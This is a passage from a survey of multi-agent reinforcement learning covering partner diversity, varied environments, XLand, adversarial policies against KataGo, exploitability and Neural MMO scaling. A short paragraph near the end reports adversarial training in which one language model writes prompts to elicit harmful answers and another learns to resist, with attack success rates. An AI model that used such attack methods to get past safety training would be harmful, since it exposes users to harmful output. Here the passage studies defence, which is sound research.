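½ × the sum over all actions of |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|

Suppose one driver turns left 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent, while another turns left 30 percent and right 70 percent. The difference is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The measure runs from 0, when all policies behave identically, to 1, when no two ever choose the same action.

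McKee's team describe expected action variation intuitively as the chance that two randomly chosen agents would act differently in the same situation. This description is exact only for agents that always do the same thing in a given situation. Two agents that each toss a fair coin to choose between left and right will differ half the time, but their expected action variation is 0 because they follow the same rule.

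Larger populations were more varied in every game. With eight policies, the measure reached 0.54 in Overcooked, 0.49 in HarvestPatch, 0.44 in Capture the Flag and 0.18 in Traffic Navigation. The low figure for traffic might explain why extra policies didn't help there, since there may be few sensible ways to drive to a destination. But extra policies didn't help in HarvestPatch either, where they differed almost as much as in Overcooked. These differences may not have changed what the learner should do, as with the kitchen partners that took different routes to do the same job.

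The study has other limits. It varied the number of levels with only one policy, and the number of policies on only one level, so it doesn't show how the two interact. It never tested the larger populations on new levels. Each policy also received the same amount of training, so a population of eight used eight times as much experience as a single policy, which may explain some of its advantage. The new levels rearranged familiar objects under unchanged rules. The results are strong evidence that varied levels make skills more general, but they leave open whether a world with more to do in it would lead to more complex behaviour.

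### Many kitchens and one partner

A program can generate millions of levels with little compute, while each new policy needs its own training run. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested whether varied levels could replace varied partners. They trained an agent only with copies of itself, but in a new layout every game, and then paired it with partners it hadn't trained with.

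The first experiment used a small game in which two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid containing two green squares. Both agents lose a point every step and earn 3 points for each step that they stand on different green squares. If the layout never changes, self-play can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down" in one run and the opposite in another. An agent trained with many partners can learn to go to whichever green square its partner doesn't, but it fails when the squares move.

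When the squares and starting positions are randomised during training, "red goes up" no longer works as a rule, because there may be no green square above red. The agent needs a rule that refers to the squares and to its partner, such as going to whichever square is closer. Two separate runs are more likely to discover the same rule of this kind than to settle on the same arbitrary direction. Random layouts have in effect the same role in this game as other-play's random relabelling of colours has in Hanabi, but they don't require anyone to specify the game's symmetries.

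On the original layout, which it had never trained on, the agent scored 0.931 with partners from other runs, close to the 0.955 a perfect player would have scored. When the researchers added two pink squares, so that the pair could succeed on either colour, the score fell to 0.404. This was still better than the 0.251 for an agent trained with many partners on that layout and the 0.083 for ordinary self-play. Varied layouts seem to remove conventions less completely when there are more good solutions.

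For Overcooked, Jha's team wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, scatters the pots, ingredients and counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10^17 solvable kitchens. The team excluded the five standard kitchens from training and gave every method three billion steps.

The agents trained in a single kitchen, including those trained with many partners, scored zero in 100 new kitchens. The agents trained across kitchens also did better with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens, even though the single-kitchen agents had trained there. Training across kitchens failed when the network had no memory, which suggests that the agents work out something about the kitchen or the partner as they play.

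The results with people were less clear. Eighty participants played in two of the standard kitchens. The cross-kitchen agent scored higher with them than agents trained in those kitchens by self-play or fictitious co-play, but lower than E3T, a method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's moves. People nonetheless rated the cross-kitchen agent as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person who plays badly may itself lower the score.

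When the researchers combined the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's random partner to training across kitchens, the average score with unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that the combination needed larger networks and longer training.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues got the combination to work in 2026, but their results also show that varied layouts leave many conventions in place. They trained eight agents by self-play across generated kitchens and put them in identical situations. In a ring-shaped kitchen, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Across the five standard kitchens, these agents averaged 0.30 on a measure of how much the policies in a population disagree, compared with 0.31 for agents trained separately in each kitchen. The comparison is imperfect because agents in an unfamiliar kitchen may disagree partly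 through confusion. Still, the 0.30 should have been much lower if varied layouts led every run to the same general rules.

The type of game probably matters as well. In Jha's game, the agents have to go to different squares, and if each is closer to a different one, distance alone determines which square each should take. In Zhang and Liang's task, the agents have to meet at one of two goals, and if each is closer to a different goal, the layout doesn't determine which agent should give way.

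### Worlds that generate new tasks

A more ambitious way to enrich the environment is to vary the goals as well as the layout. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built a system called XLand, in which a task has three parts:

- a *world*, meaning the terrain and the starting positions of objects and players;
- a *game*, which gives each of up to three players a goal;
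- the *co-players*, which are policies trained earlier or very simple ones.

Goals are combinations of simple relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing". In hide-and-seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. A goal can also include alternatives, such as holding a purple sphere or standing near a yellow one.

Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so before training on a task, the system tried it ten times with the learner and ten times with a policy that acts at random. It accepted the task only if the learner rarely scored very well but reliably did better than the random policy, and the random policy scored badly. The thresholds changed during training, through an evolving population like the one in the Capture the Flag project.

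After five generations of training, the best agent scored at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve. It could play hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which the researchers had excluded from training. In one test it needed to reach a high platform without a ramp, a situation that never arose in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed, perhaps by luck, against the platform, then froze the slab in place and walked up it.

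The researchers had 13 versions of the agent, taken from different stages of training, play hide-and-seek against one another. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, and the two skills improved alternately, as in an arms race. But these versions had never trained against one another or on hide-and-seek. They had learned from other games, some of which rewarded them for seeing another player. An arms race in a particular game may therefore be unnecessary if the world contains enough related games.

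Stooke's team called the process potentially open-ended, "limited only by the expressivity of the environment space" and the agent's network. They also removed parts of the training and measured the change in the score that the agent reached or exceeded on 90 percent of games. Removing the selection of suitable tasks reduced this score by about 65 percent, while removing the evolving population reduced it by about 20 percent. This comparison doesn't show that tasks matter more than other agents, because the evolving population was mainly a way to adjust the learning settings and the rules for selecting tasks, and every version of the experiment kept a varied set of co-players. Each task also came with its own co-players, so selecting tasks meant selecting co-players too.

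A successor, XLand 2.0, varied the laws of the world. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added "production rules", which specify what happens when certain objects meet. For example, a purple cube might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube when they come close together. The system could hide all or part of a rule, so an agent had to discover it by experiment. The agent got up to six attempts at each task during training and remembered earlier attempts, though the world was reset each time.

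The space contained more than 10^40 possible tasks, many of them for a single player. The trained agent learned to solve unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as fast as practised human players, without further changes to its network. How well it adapted depended partly on the size and complexity of the set of training tasks. This is better evidence for the environment view than the studies of new layouts, because a richer set of rules led to a different kind of skill, learning by experiment.

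People still wrote the language for XLand's rules and goals, so the limit has moved from the individual task to the generator. The generator can combine "near" and "holding" in many ways, but it cannot add a relation that the language lacks, such as ownership or debt.

### Environments written by a learner

Researchers are now trying to remove that limit by having a model write the environments. The idea comes from unsupervised environment design, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes as a game between a student and a teacher that generates levels. The teacher often aims for high regret, the gap between the student's score on a level and the best possible score. Another approach favours levels that the student solves only some of the time, for the same reason that self-play favours equally matched opponents.

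Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, used one language model as both teacher and student. As teacher, it writes a complete environment as a computer program, along with a hint. As student, it tries to solve the environment with and without the hint. The teacher's reward is the difference between the two scores:

- If the student succeeds 80 percent of the time with the hint and 30 percent without it, the teacher earns 0.5.
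- If the environment is impossible, both scores are zero and the teacher earns nothing.
- If the environment is trivial, both scores are perfect and the teacher again earns nothing.

The researchers justify the design by arguing that an agent exhausts any fixed set of environments, and that a model inventing its own problems cannot pose any that go beyond what it already knows. To address the second problem, they gave the teacher documents from a large text collection and a record of the environments it had already written. They found both additions critical. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 5.3 points more on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning than the best model trained on fixed environments.

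The need for outside documents supports the view that a learner playing with itself eventually runs out of new material to learn from. But the environments came from a form of self-play, in which one copy of a model set problems for another. *COvolve* (2026) goes further and treats environment design as a two-player zero-sum game, in which the designer gains whenever the policy fails. Because an opponent creates the richer environment in such systems, it is hard to tell whether the environment or the opponent drives the learning.

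### Why a rich world may still need competitors

A lone agent can leave much of its environment unused. In Neural MMO, agents explored more of the map when more agents shared it, which Suarez and colleagues attribute to pressure to avoid competition. The simulated larvae described earlier settled for poor feeding grounds when they trained alone. In hide-and-seek, the boxes would have been of little use without other agents to hide from.

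XLand also provides some evidence of this. From the third generation on, the selected tasks shifted towards stronger opponents and more competitive games, although nobody had programmed the system to prefer either. Stooke and colleagues explain that these tasks were hard because agents had to compete with capable opponents. So even in a world built to offer a huge variety of tasks, much of the useful difficulty came from other players.

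The difficulty of the environment and the difficulty of the opponent also depend on each other. An opponent that has learned to block is hard to get past in a narrow doorway, but neither the doorway alone nor the same opponent in an open field poses much difficulty. *MAESTRO*, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), therefore selects environments and co-players jointly. It keeps a separate store of environments for each co-player and returns to the pairings on which the learner has the most room to improve.

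If competition magnifies what an environment offers, adding other agents should help more in a varied environment than in a fixed one. Zhang, Liang and colleagues came close to testing this with a meeting task, though they varied the partners instead of adding more agents. They trained agents in four ways and tested each way with unfamiliar partners and new goal positions.

| Partners in training | Same goal positions every game | Varied goal positions |
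|---|---|---|
| Copies of the learner | Failed | About half the best score |
| Varied partners | Failed | Best score |

Varied partners did not help in new surroundings if the learner had trained in only one layout, but they roughly doubled the score if it had trained in many, as the magnifier argument predicts. However, the best method's extra training in prediction may explain some of the improvement. The task also measures whether agents can apply a simple skill with new partners in new places. Testing whether the same holds for new kinds of behaviour would require a different experiment that varies both the number of agents and what they can build or exchange.

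## Whether more training removes the weaknesses of self-play

When a strong program loses to an odd strategy, it may not have trained for long enough. Or self-play may rarely produce that strategy, because each copy only practices against what other copies do. Blind spots should shrink as training continues if the problem is too little training, but if the problem is self-play, a program could keep improving in ordinary play and still have them.

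Go should be a favourable case for self-play. It is a two-player zero-sum game, where the theoretical guarantees are strongest, and the best programs are far stronger than any person.

### Training an adversary for KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its newest network had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one data-centre graphics card. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo:

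1. They froze KataGo, so that it stopped learning.
2. They gave the adversary random starting weights and had it play against the frozen program.
3. They trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
5. Whenever it won often enough, they gave it a harder opponent. It started with early versions of KataGo, moved on to later ones, and finally faced the newest version with increasing amounts of search.

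The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary exploited a weakness in how KataGo ended games. Under the rules used in training, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's territory, and when KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed too, ending the game while it was ahead. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

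A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. This adversary gets KataGo to form a connected ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

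Searching further ahead makes KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still wins most games. Search is usually measured in "visits", or simulated continuations, per move. The adversary won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It won 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 percent of 50 games at ten million, which would take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

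The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary is not a strong Go player and loses to human amateurs. These results form a cycle at a level of skill where the spinning-top account predicts few cycles.

Wang's team also tested the attack on older versions of KataGo. The finished adversary did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training but not against a much earlier one. Another attack beat the earliest version but did not work well on the later two. KataGo's weaknesses therefore seem to have changed during training, and at least one serious weakness remained at the end.

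### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, especially one that was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies.

People could use the attack more effectively. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing on a public server without a computer's help, the researcher won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used the same idea to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

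KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses before. A serious blind spot can therefore go undiscovered through years of games against strong human players.

### How far the defences held

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary, using only 32 visits per move. Wang's team then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

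Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- *More practice with known attacks.* They attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had had more than twice as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network.
- *Repeated attack and defence.* They trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
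- *A different kind of network.* KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

The table shows how the best-known ring attacks did against each program. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary.

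| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
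| Vision transformer, no special defence | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different adversaries with different amounts of training, so they don't show a steady trend. The May 2024 network lost more often than its predecessor at the same number of visits, perhaps only because it faced a better attack.

Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already faced. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in most games. But a new adversary from outside those rounds won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, with less than 5 percent of KataGo's computation. It won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder. The ninth-round adversary did far better at high visits, though it needed 26 percent as much computation as KataGo.

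Tseng's team also found a weakness that involves no ring. The December 2023 network would needlessly give away two stones and then need to capture one back, which is illegal under a rule against repeating an earlier board position. The adversary that exploited this won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, although its success fell more sharply with more search than that of the ring attacks.

These are the latest published attacks and defences on KataGo that Tseng and colleagues report, and KataGo has continued to train since. Newer networks may be harder to beat, but the 2024 results give no reason to assume the problem is gone.

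### Why self-play misses these positions

KataGo's developer has blamed a combination of the network's design and a shortage of examples. In a 2023 discussion under *Go has been un-solved*, the developer suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. On a ring of stones, the same information can return to where it started. A simple method of this kind would still give the right answer in more than 99.9 percent of cases, so training does little to push the network towards a better one.

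The vision transformer has the same weakness, so convolutional networks are less likely to be the cause. But it trained for only 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of KataGo's total, so a larger or better-trained transformer might still learn to handle rings.

In a later discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer put more weight on the shortage of examples. Fights over rings vary in the size of the ring, the space inside it, the condition of the trapped stones, and much else. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them and few rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't seem to carry over to rings. Each adversary probably learns to exploit one or two of many weaknesses and then stops exploring for others.

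The two-stone giveaway fits the same explanation. The network receives the repetition rule as an input, but the exact rule almost never changes which move is best. When the developer changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

If self-play lacks only examples, longer training should eventually help, though perhaps very slowly. If a kind of position comes up once in a million games, training ten times as long gives ten times as many examples only if stronger players don't reach such positions less often. And a copy that doesn't know how to attack a ring will often let the other copy survive with a bad position, so the agent will learn the wrong lesson from many of those examples.

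Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weaknesses. An opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions may discourage exploration and leave both players in a local equilibrium. They suggest trying methods that train a population of policies, such as policy-space response oracles, but haven't shown that these would fix the problem in Go.

In a simpler setting, training with populations of agents has reduced exploitability without eliminating it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, in a two-player fighting game, agents trained with a league or with policy-space response oracles were harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. But a newly trained exploiter beat each of them in more than half its games, and people could win fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks. The comparison is weak evidence about self-play in particular,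 because the single-player agent trained without a second learning player.

### Measuring exploitability exactly

An adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better one might win more. If a win in Go scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the players take each colour equally often, an adversary that wins 97.3 percent of games averages 0.946 points. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is therefore at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. But an adversary's failure to win may only mean that it was poorly trained.

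Small games allow an exact answer. Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the first player's average score when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. The exploitability of the pair is

[max over π₁′ of *J*(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of *J*(π₁, π₂′)] / 2

Exploitability is the average score of a perfect adversary that plays half its games in each seat. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1. If the player chooses rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, the best reply is to always play paper, which wins half the games, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25.

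The calculation is harder in a game with hidden information, because the adversary has to act without knowing the full state. An *information state* is everything that one player has seen and done so far. To find the perfect adversary, a program must:

1. ask the fixed policy how likely it is to choose each action in every one of its information states;
2. use these probabilities to work out how likely each hidden situation is, given what the adversary has seen;
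3. start at the end of the game and work backwards, choosing the adversary's best action in each of its information states.

Every part of the game matters, including parts that ordinary play never reaches, because a perfect adversary might go there.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, made this calculation practical for five games with 6 million to 27 million information states each. One is a form of liar's dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex played on nine cells with the opponent's moves hidden. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. The largest of the five games has about 29 billion states. The researchers used a representation about a thousand times more compact than the full game, which let them compute exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds. Earlier studies had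 mostly reported exact figures for games with fewer than 25,000 information states.

The same approach can't work for the games that made self-play famous, because they have too many possibilities to go through. Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements. A computer that checked 20 billion of them a minute would need about 10^17 years to check them all. Go has about 10^172 possible states.

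### Simple self-play against population methods

Researchers have long thought that plain self-play with neural networks is unsuitable for games with hidden information, where good players often have to randomise and self-play tends to cycle. Many therefore built methods on fictitious play, policy-space response oracles, or counterfactual regret minimisation, which adjusts a player's choices according to how much better the alternatives would have done.

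Rudolph's team suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods would do as well if researchers tuned them properly. These methods directly raise the probability of actions that led to good results. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses each new policy to maximise

expected score − α × (distance from a reference policy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current policy)

The reference policy usually acts at random. The α term pulls the player towards it, and the η term keeps each update small. In rock-paper-scissors, a player facing too much rock would otherwise shift too far towards paper. With both terms, it shifts only part of the way and keeps playing all three moves, so the cycle shrinks towards the equilibrium. PPO, the standard algorithm in much of reinforcement learning, has terms that do roughly the same.

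The researchers compared three policy-gradient methods with four others on all five games. For each method and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five combinations ten more times each. In total, they did 7,000 training runs of ten million steps. None of the other four methods did better overall than the policy-gradient methods, and most did much worse.

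The table gives figures for two of the games. The exact solver stores a separate strategy for every information state, so it shows what is possible in games this small. The figures for magnetic mirror descent come from the researchers' check of their version of the algorithm.

| Method | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | about 0.001 or less | about 0.001 |
| Magnetic mirror descent in self-play | about 0.14 | about 0.20 |
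| Policy-space response oracles, best tenth of settings | 0.79 or less | 0.75 or less |
| Policy-space response oracles, median setting | 0.99 | 1.00 |

An exploitability of 0.14 is equivalent to a perfect adversary winning 57 percent of games and losing 43 percent. Policy-space response oracles at the median setting lost almost every game to a perfect adversary. Training each new policy for up to 20 times as long made this method's results worse, probably because it could then add fewer policies within the ten million steps.

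The amount of randomness seems to have mattered a great deal. Policy-gradient methods did best with a bonus for random behaviour between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01. Earlier comparisons may therefore have understated how well self-play can perform.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter. Four of the five games are similar, and the study included only the original version of policy-space response oracles, not its dozens of successors. Ten million steps may also be too few for a method that has to train one policy after another. In preliminary experiments, all the methods kept becoming less exploitable after ten million steps, which somewhat supports the view that more training helps.

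*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar trend in a three-player version of liar's poker, a bluffing game. It trained new opponents to exploit saved versions of its agent. These opponents earned about one point a round against a version with 10,000 steps of self-play, and less and less against later versions. Again, these results give only a lower limit on exploitability.

These results don't conflict with those from Go. A player that acts partly at random will come across most kinds of position on a nine-cell board, but on Go's 361-point board, a player trained by self-play can improve for years without meeting enough of the positions an adversary would choose.

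### Superhuman play in Stratego

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test of regularised self-play, in which a Stratego program called Ataraxos was trained for less than $8,000. One network learned to arrange the 40 pieces and another learned to move them, both entirely through self-play. A third network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, which let the program search ahead during a game.

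Training started with large updates and a strong pull towards random play, then gradually reduced both. If the pull weakened too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play became predictable, it stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit. With a poor schedule, longer training could therefore have made the program weaker in the worst case.

Over three weeks, Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom another veteran player calls the best in Stratego's history. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play, had time to prepare between games, and earned a bonus for each win or draw. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

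More games in training did not by themselves make a program harder to beat. DeepNash, an earlier program, trained on about 5.5 billion games, compared with 163 million for Ataraxos. It won 42 of 50 games online in 2022, but those opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

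Self-play can mislead a program about how other players behave, as the search component of Ataraxos shows. When Ataraxos searches, it assumes that both sides will play as its own network would. To limit the damage when that assumption is wrong, it keeps its final choice close to the network's original one. With this restriction, search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218. Without it, search lowered the rating to 1733 because it relied on patterns in the network's play that other opponents didn't share.

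Niemeijer also played Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the game, against a related program. He lost the first 50-game series 26 to 21, with three draws. He then lost to the same program with search added, 31 to 14, with five draws. By then he had learned something about the program's style, but he apparently found no weakness large enough to make up for the added search.

Plain self-play has also succeeded at Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players can't see most of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

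These programs show that self-play can reach superhuman strength without a league or human games, even with a great deal of hidden information. They provide much less evidence about blind spots. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, whereas the adversary that beat KataGo trained for the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a graphics card. Someone would have to train an adversary against Ataraxos to compare how vulnerable the two programs are. Stratego programs may turn out to be less exploitable than Go programs, because a player that randomises its setup and moves is harder to steer into a particular trap.

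### Self-play between language models

Self-play has recently spread from games to the training of language models. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses multi-turn zero-sum games to improve a model's reasoning. This approach assumes that some of what a model learns by playing against itself is useful outside the game. The gains from SPADE, described earlier, carried over to tests of reasoning, though not all the new material came from self-play.

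Higher scores on reasoning tests show that a model has improved on average, as KataGo's rating does in Go, but finding its blind spots requires an opponent that looks for them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training one language model to write prompts that elicit harmful answers and another to resist them. Three established attack methods, each adapting to its target, succeeded 7, 10 and 25 percent of the time against the trained defender, compared with 45, 49 and 62 percent against the original model. Training against an opponent greatly reduced the weakness without removing it, much as in Go. The comparison doesn't show whether two separate models learn more than one model playing both roles, because it doesn't isolate that difference.

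### What would decide the question

The programs compared so far differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of more training. In a direct test, researchers would train several Go programs by self-play alone, without positions from known attacks, each with ten times as much computation as the last. They would then train several new adversaries against each program and record how much computation an adversary needs to win half its games at a fixed number of visits.

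If blind spots come from too little training, the computation needed to find an attack should grow much faster than the computation used to train the program, until attacks become impractical. If it stays level or grows only in proportion, attackers will keep their advantage however long the program trains. Training a second set of programs in a league, with the same total computation, would show whether varied opponents make attacks require more computation than extra self-play does.

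Such an experiment would take a lot of computation, most of it to train the attackers. In the nine rounds that Tseng's team ran, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. A smaller version could use the five games with exact exploitability and run self-play for a hundred times as many steps. If exploitability levelled off well above zero, that would be strong evidence against the view that more training is enough. A fall to nearly zero would be less conclusive, because a board with nine cells allows few of the rare kinds of position that defeated KataGo.

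## Whether the number of agents itself changes what is learned

If agents learn something in a world of 128 agents that they do not learn in a world of 16, the cause may be something other than the number of agents. On the same map, 128 agents are also eight times as crowded. If they all share a network, that network gets more experience from every step. If they have separate networks, each agent has to deal with more kinds of neighbour. Enlarging the map removes the crowding but gives the agents more ground to explore.

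The number of agents equals their density multiplied by the area, so researchers cannot change it while keeping both density and area fixed. They can only infer its effect by changing it in different ways and comparing the results.

Some of the experiments described earlier suggest that a few extra agents can matter. Hide-and-seek in an open area produced more stages with up to three players per side than with one, and groups of 32 simulated larvae found feeding grounds that a single larva missed. The case for large populations also requires that going from dozens of agents to hundreds or thousands adds something new.

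### Crowding in Neural MMO

In the 2019 version of Neural MMO, an agent starts with 32 units of food and uses one per time step. It gains five units by stepping onto a forest tile, which strips the tile, and the tile takes 40 steps on average to regrow. An agent therefore needs about eight forest tiles to itself, even if it returns to each one the moment it regrows. A lone agent can easily find that many, but 128 agents need about 1,000, on a map of perhaps 80 by 80 tiles that also contains grass, stone and water.

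Suarez and colleagues trained one policy in worlds of up to 16 agents, two in worlds of up to 32, four in worlds of up to 64, and eight in worlds of up to 128. Borrowing an idea from commercial online games, which sometimes merge the players of two servers, they then put the policies from two settings into the same world and compared how long each side's agents survived. Agents from the larger setting always survived longer, whatever the number of agents in the merged world.

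The number of policies doubled each time the limit on agents doubled, so these tournaments can't separate the effects of the two. Each policy trained on the same number of lifetimes, so the eight policies together had eight times as much experience as the single one. On the other hand, the researchers kept the size of each training batch fixed and split it among the policies, so each policy in the larger settings learned from less data per update, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

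Suarez and colleagues report that policies from smaller settings did badly even against a similar number of agents, which counts against familiarity with crowds as an explanation for the result. The policies did differ in that familiarity. Each experiment used 100 worlds, and each world's population limit was a random number up to the maximum, so policies from the largest setting had practised in both sparse and crowded worlds, while policies from the smallest had never met more than 15 others.

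The remaining factor is the number of policies. The policy from the smallest setting had trained only with copies of itself and first faced unfamiliar policies in a tournament, whereas each policy from the largest setting had trained with seven others. The experiments with Hanabi and Overcooked showed that an agent trained only with its own copies can do badly with unfamiliar partners in a two-player game.

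The researchers also varied the number of agents and the number of policies separately, on a single fixed map. Larger populations covered more of the map, and when there were more policies, each tended to keep to its own region. Agents sharing a single policy followed one deep route into the map, while eight policies produced many shorter routes in different places. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) adds a run with 32 policies, in which the agents filled all the available routes.

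Suarez and colleagues suggest that each policy settled where there was enough food for all its copies. These niches were defined by place, though, and agents in different regions all did the same work.

Much of what agents learned from crowding was to avoid each other. To measure this, the researchers placed a hypothetical second agent on each nearby tile in turn and recorded how the network's prediction of the first agent's survival changed. After only a few minutes of training, these predictions formed a bull's-eye around the agent, because it had learned to avoid close neighbours. Agents seem to have explored more widely as a by-product of this avoidance.

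Groups of every size explored well when the map changed from game to game. A varied environment apparently had the same effect on exploration as a large number of agents.

### From four agents to a thousand

Suarez and colleagues tested a wider range in 2021. They switched off combat and trained agents for one day with limits of 4, 32 or 256 agents per world. One network controlled all the agents in each run, so the number of policies stayed the same.

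| Limit on agents in training | Average lifetime in steps | Average distance from starting point | Average foraging skill level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 | 19.9 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 | 21.6 |

Agents from the smallest groups found food only near where they started. When tested with a higher limit on group size, these agents overcrowded the area and starved. Staying near the start had been sensible during training, because an agent with three neighbours has little reason to travel.

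Density rose up to 64-fold in this experiment, and the amount of experience probably changed too. Every group trained for the same time, but a step with 256 agents produces far more observations than a step with four. The smallest groups also learned unstably. Too little competition or too little data in each update could have caused this.

More agents did not produce sophisticated teamwork. In another test, 128 agents played in teams of four with shared rewards. They learned nothing significant until the researchers prevented teammates from attacking each other and added a reward for attacking opponents. Even then, each team split into pairs that fought other pairs. The hiders in hide-and-seek, who played in teams of two or three, divided their work more elaborately, but they also had much more training and objects to move.

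The largest test had a limit of 1,024 agents. They learned to explore, forage and fight, but learning was less stable than in worlds of up to 256, and further training made the policy worse. This is weak evidence that 1,024 agents are too many, because several other things changed:

- The map grew from 128 by 128 tiles to 1,024 by 1,024. At the limit, there were 64 tiles per agent in the smaller world and 1,024 in the larger, so the world with more agents was far less crowded.
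- The training horizon grew from 1,024 steps to 8,192.
- Each training batch covered 512 steps of the world instead of 8,192, which could by itself make learning less stable.

The researchers also moved each policy into the other world without further training. The policy trained in the small world survived for an average of 73 steps in the large world, compared with 57 for the policy trained in the large world. It also travelled further from its starting point. Since each policy was surrounded by copies of itself, some of the difference in survival may reflect less dangerous neighbours.

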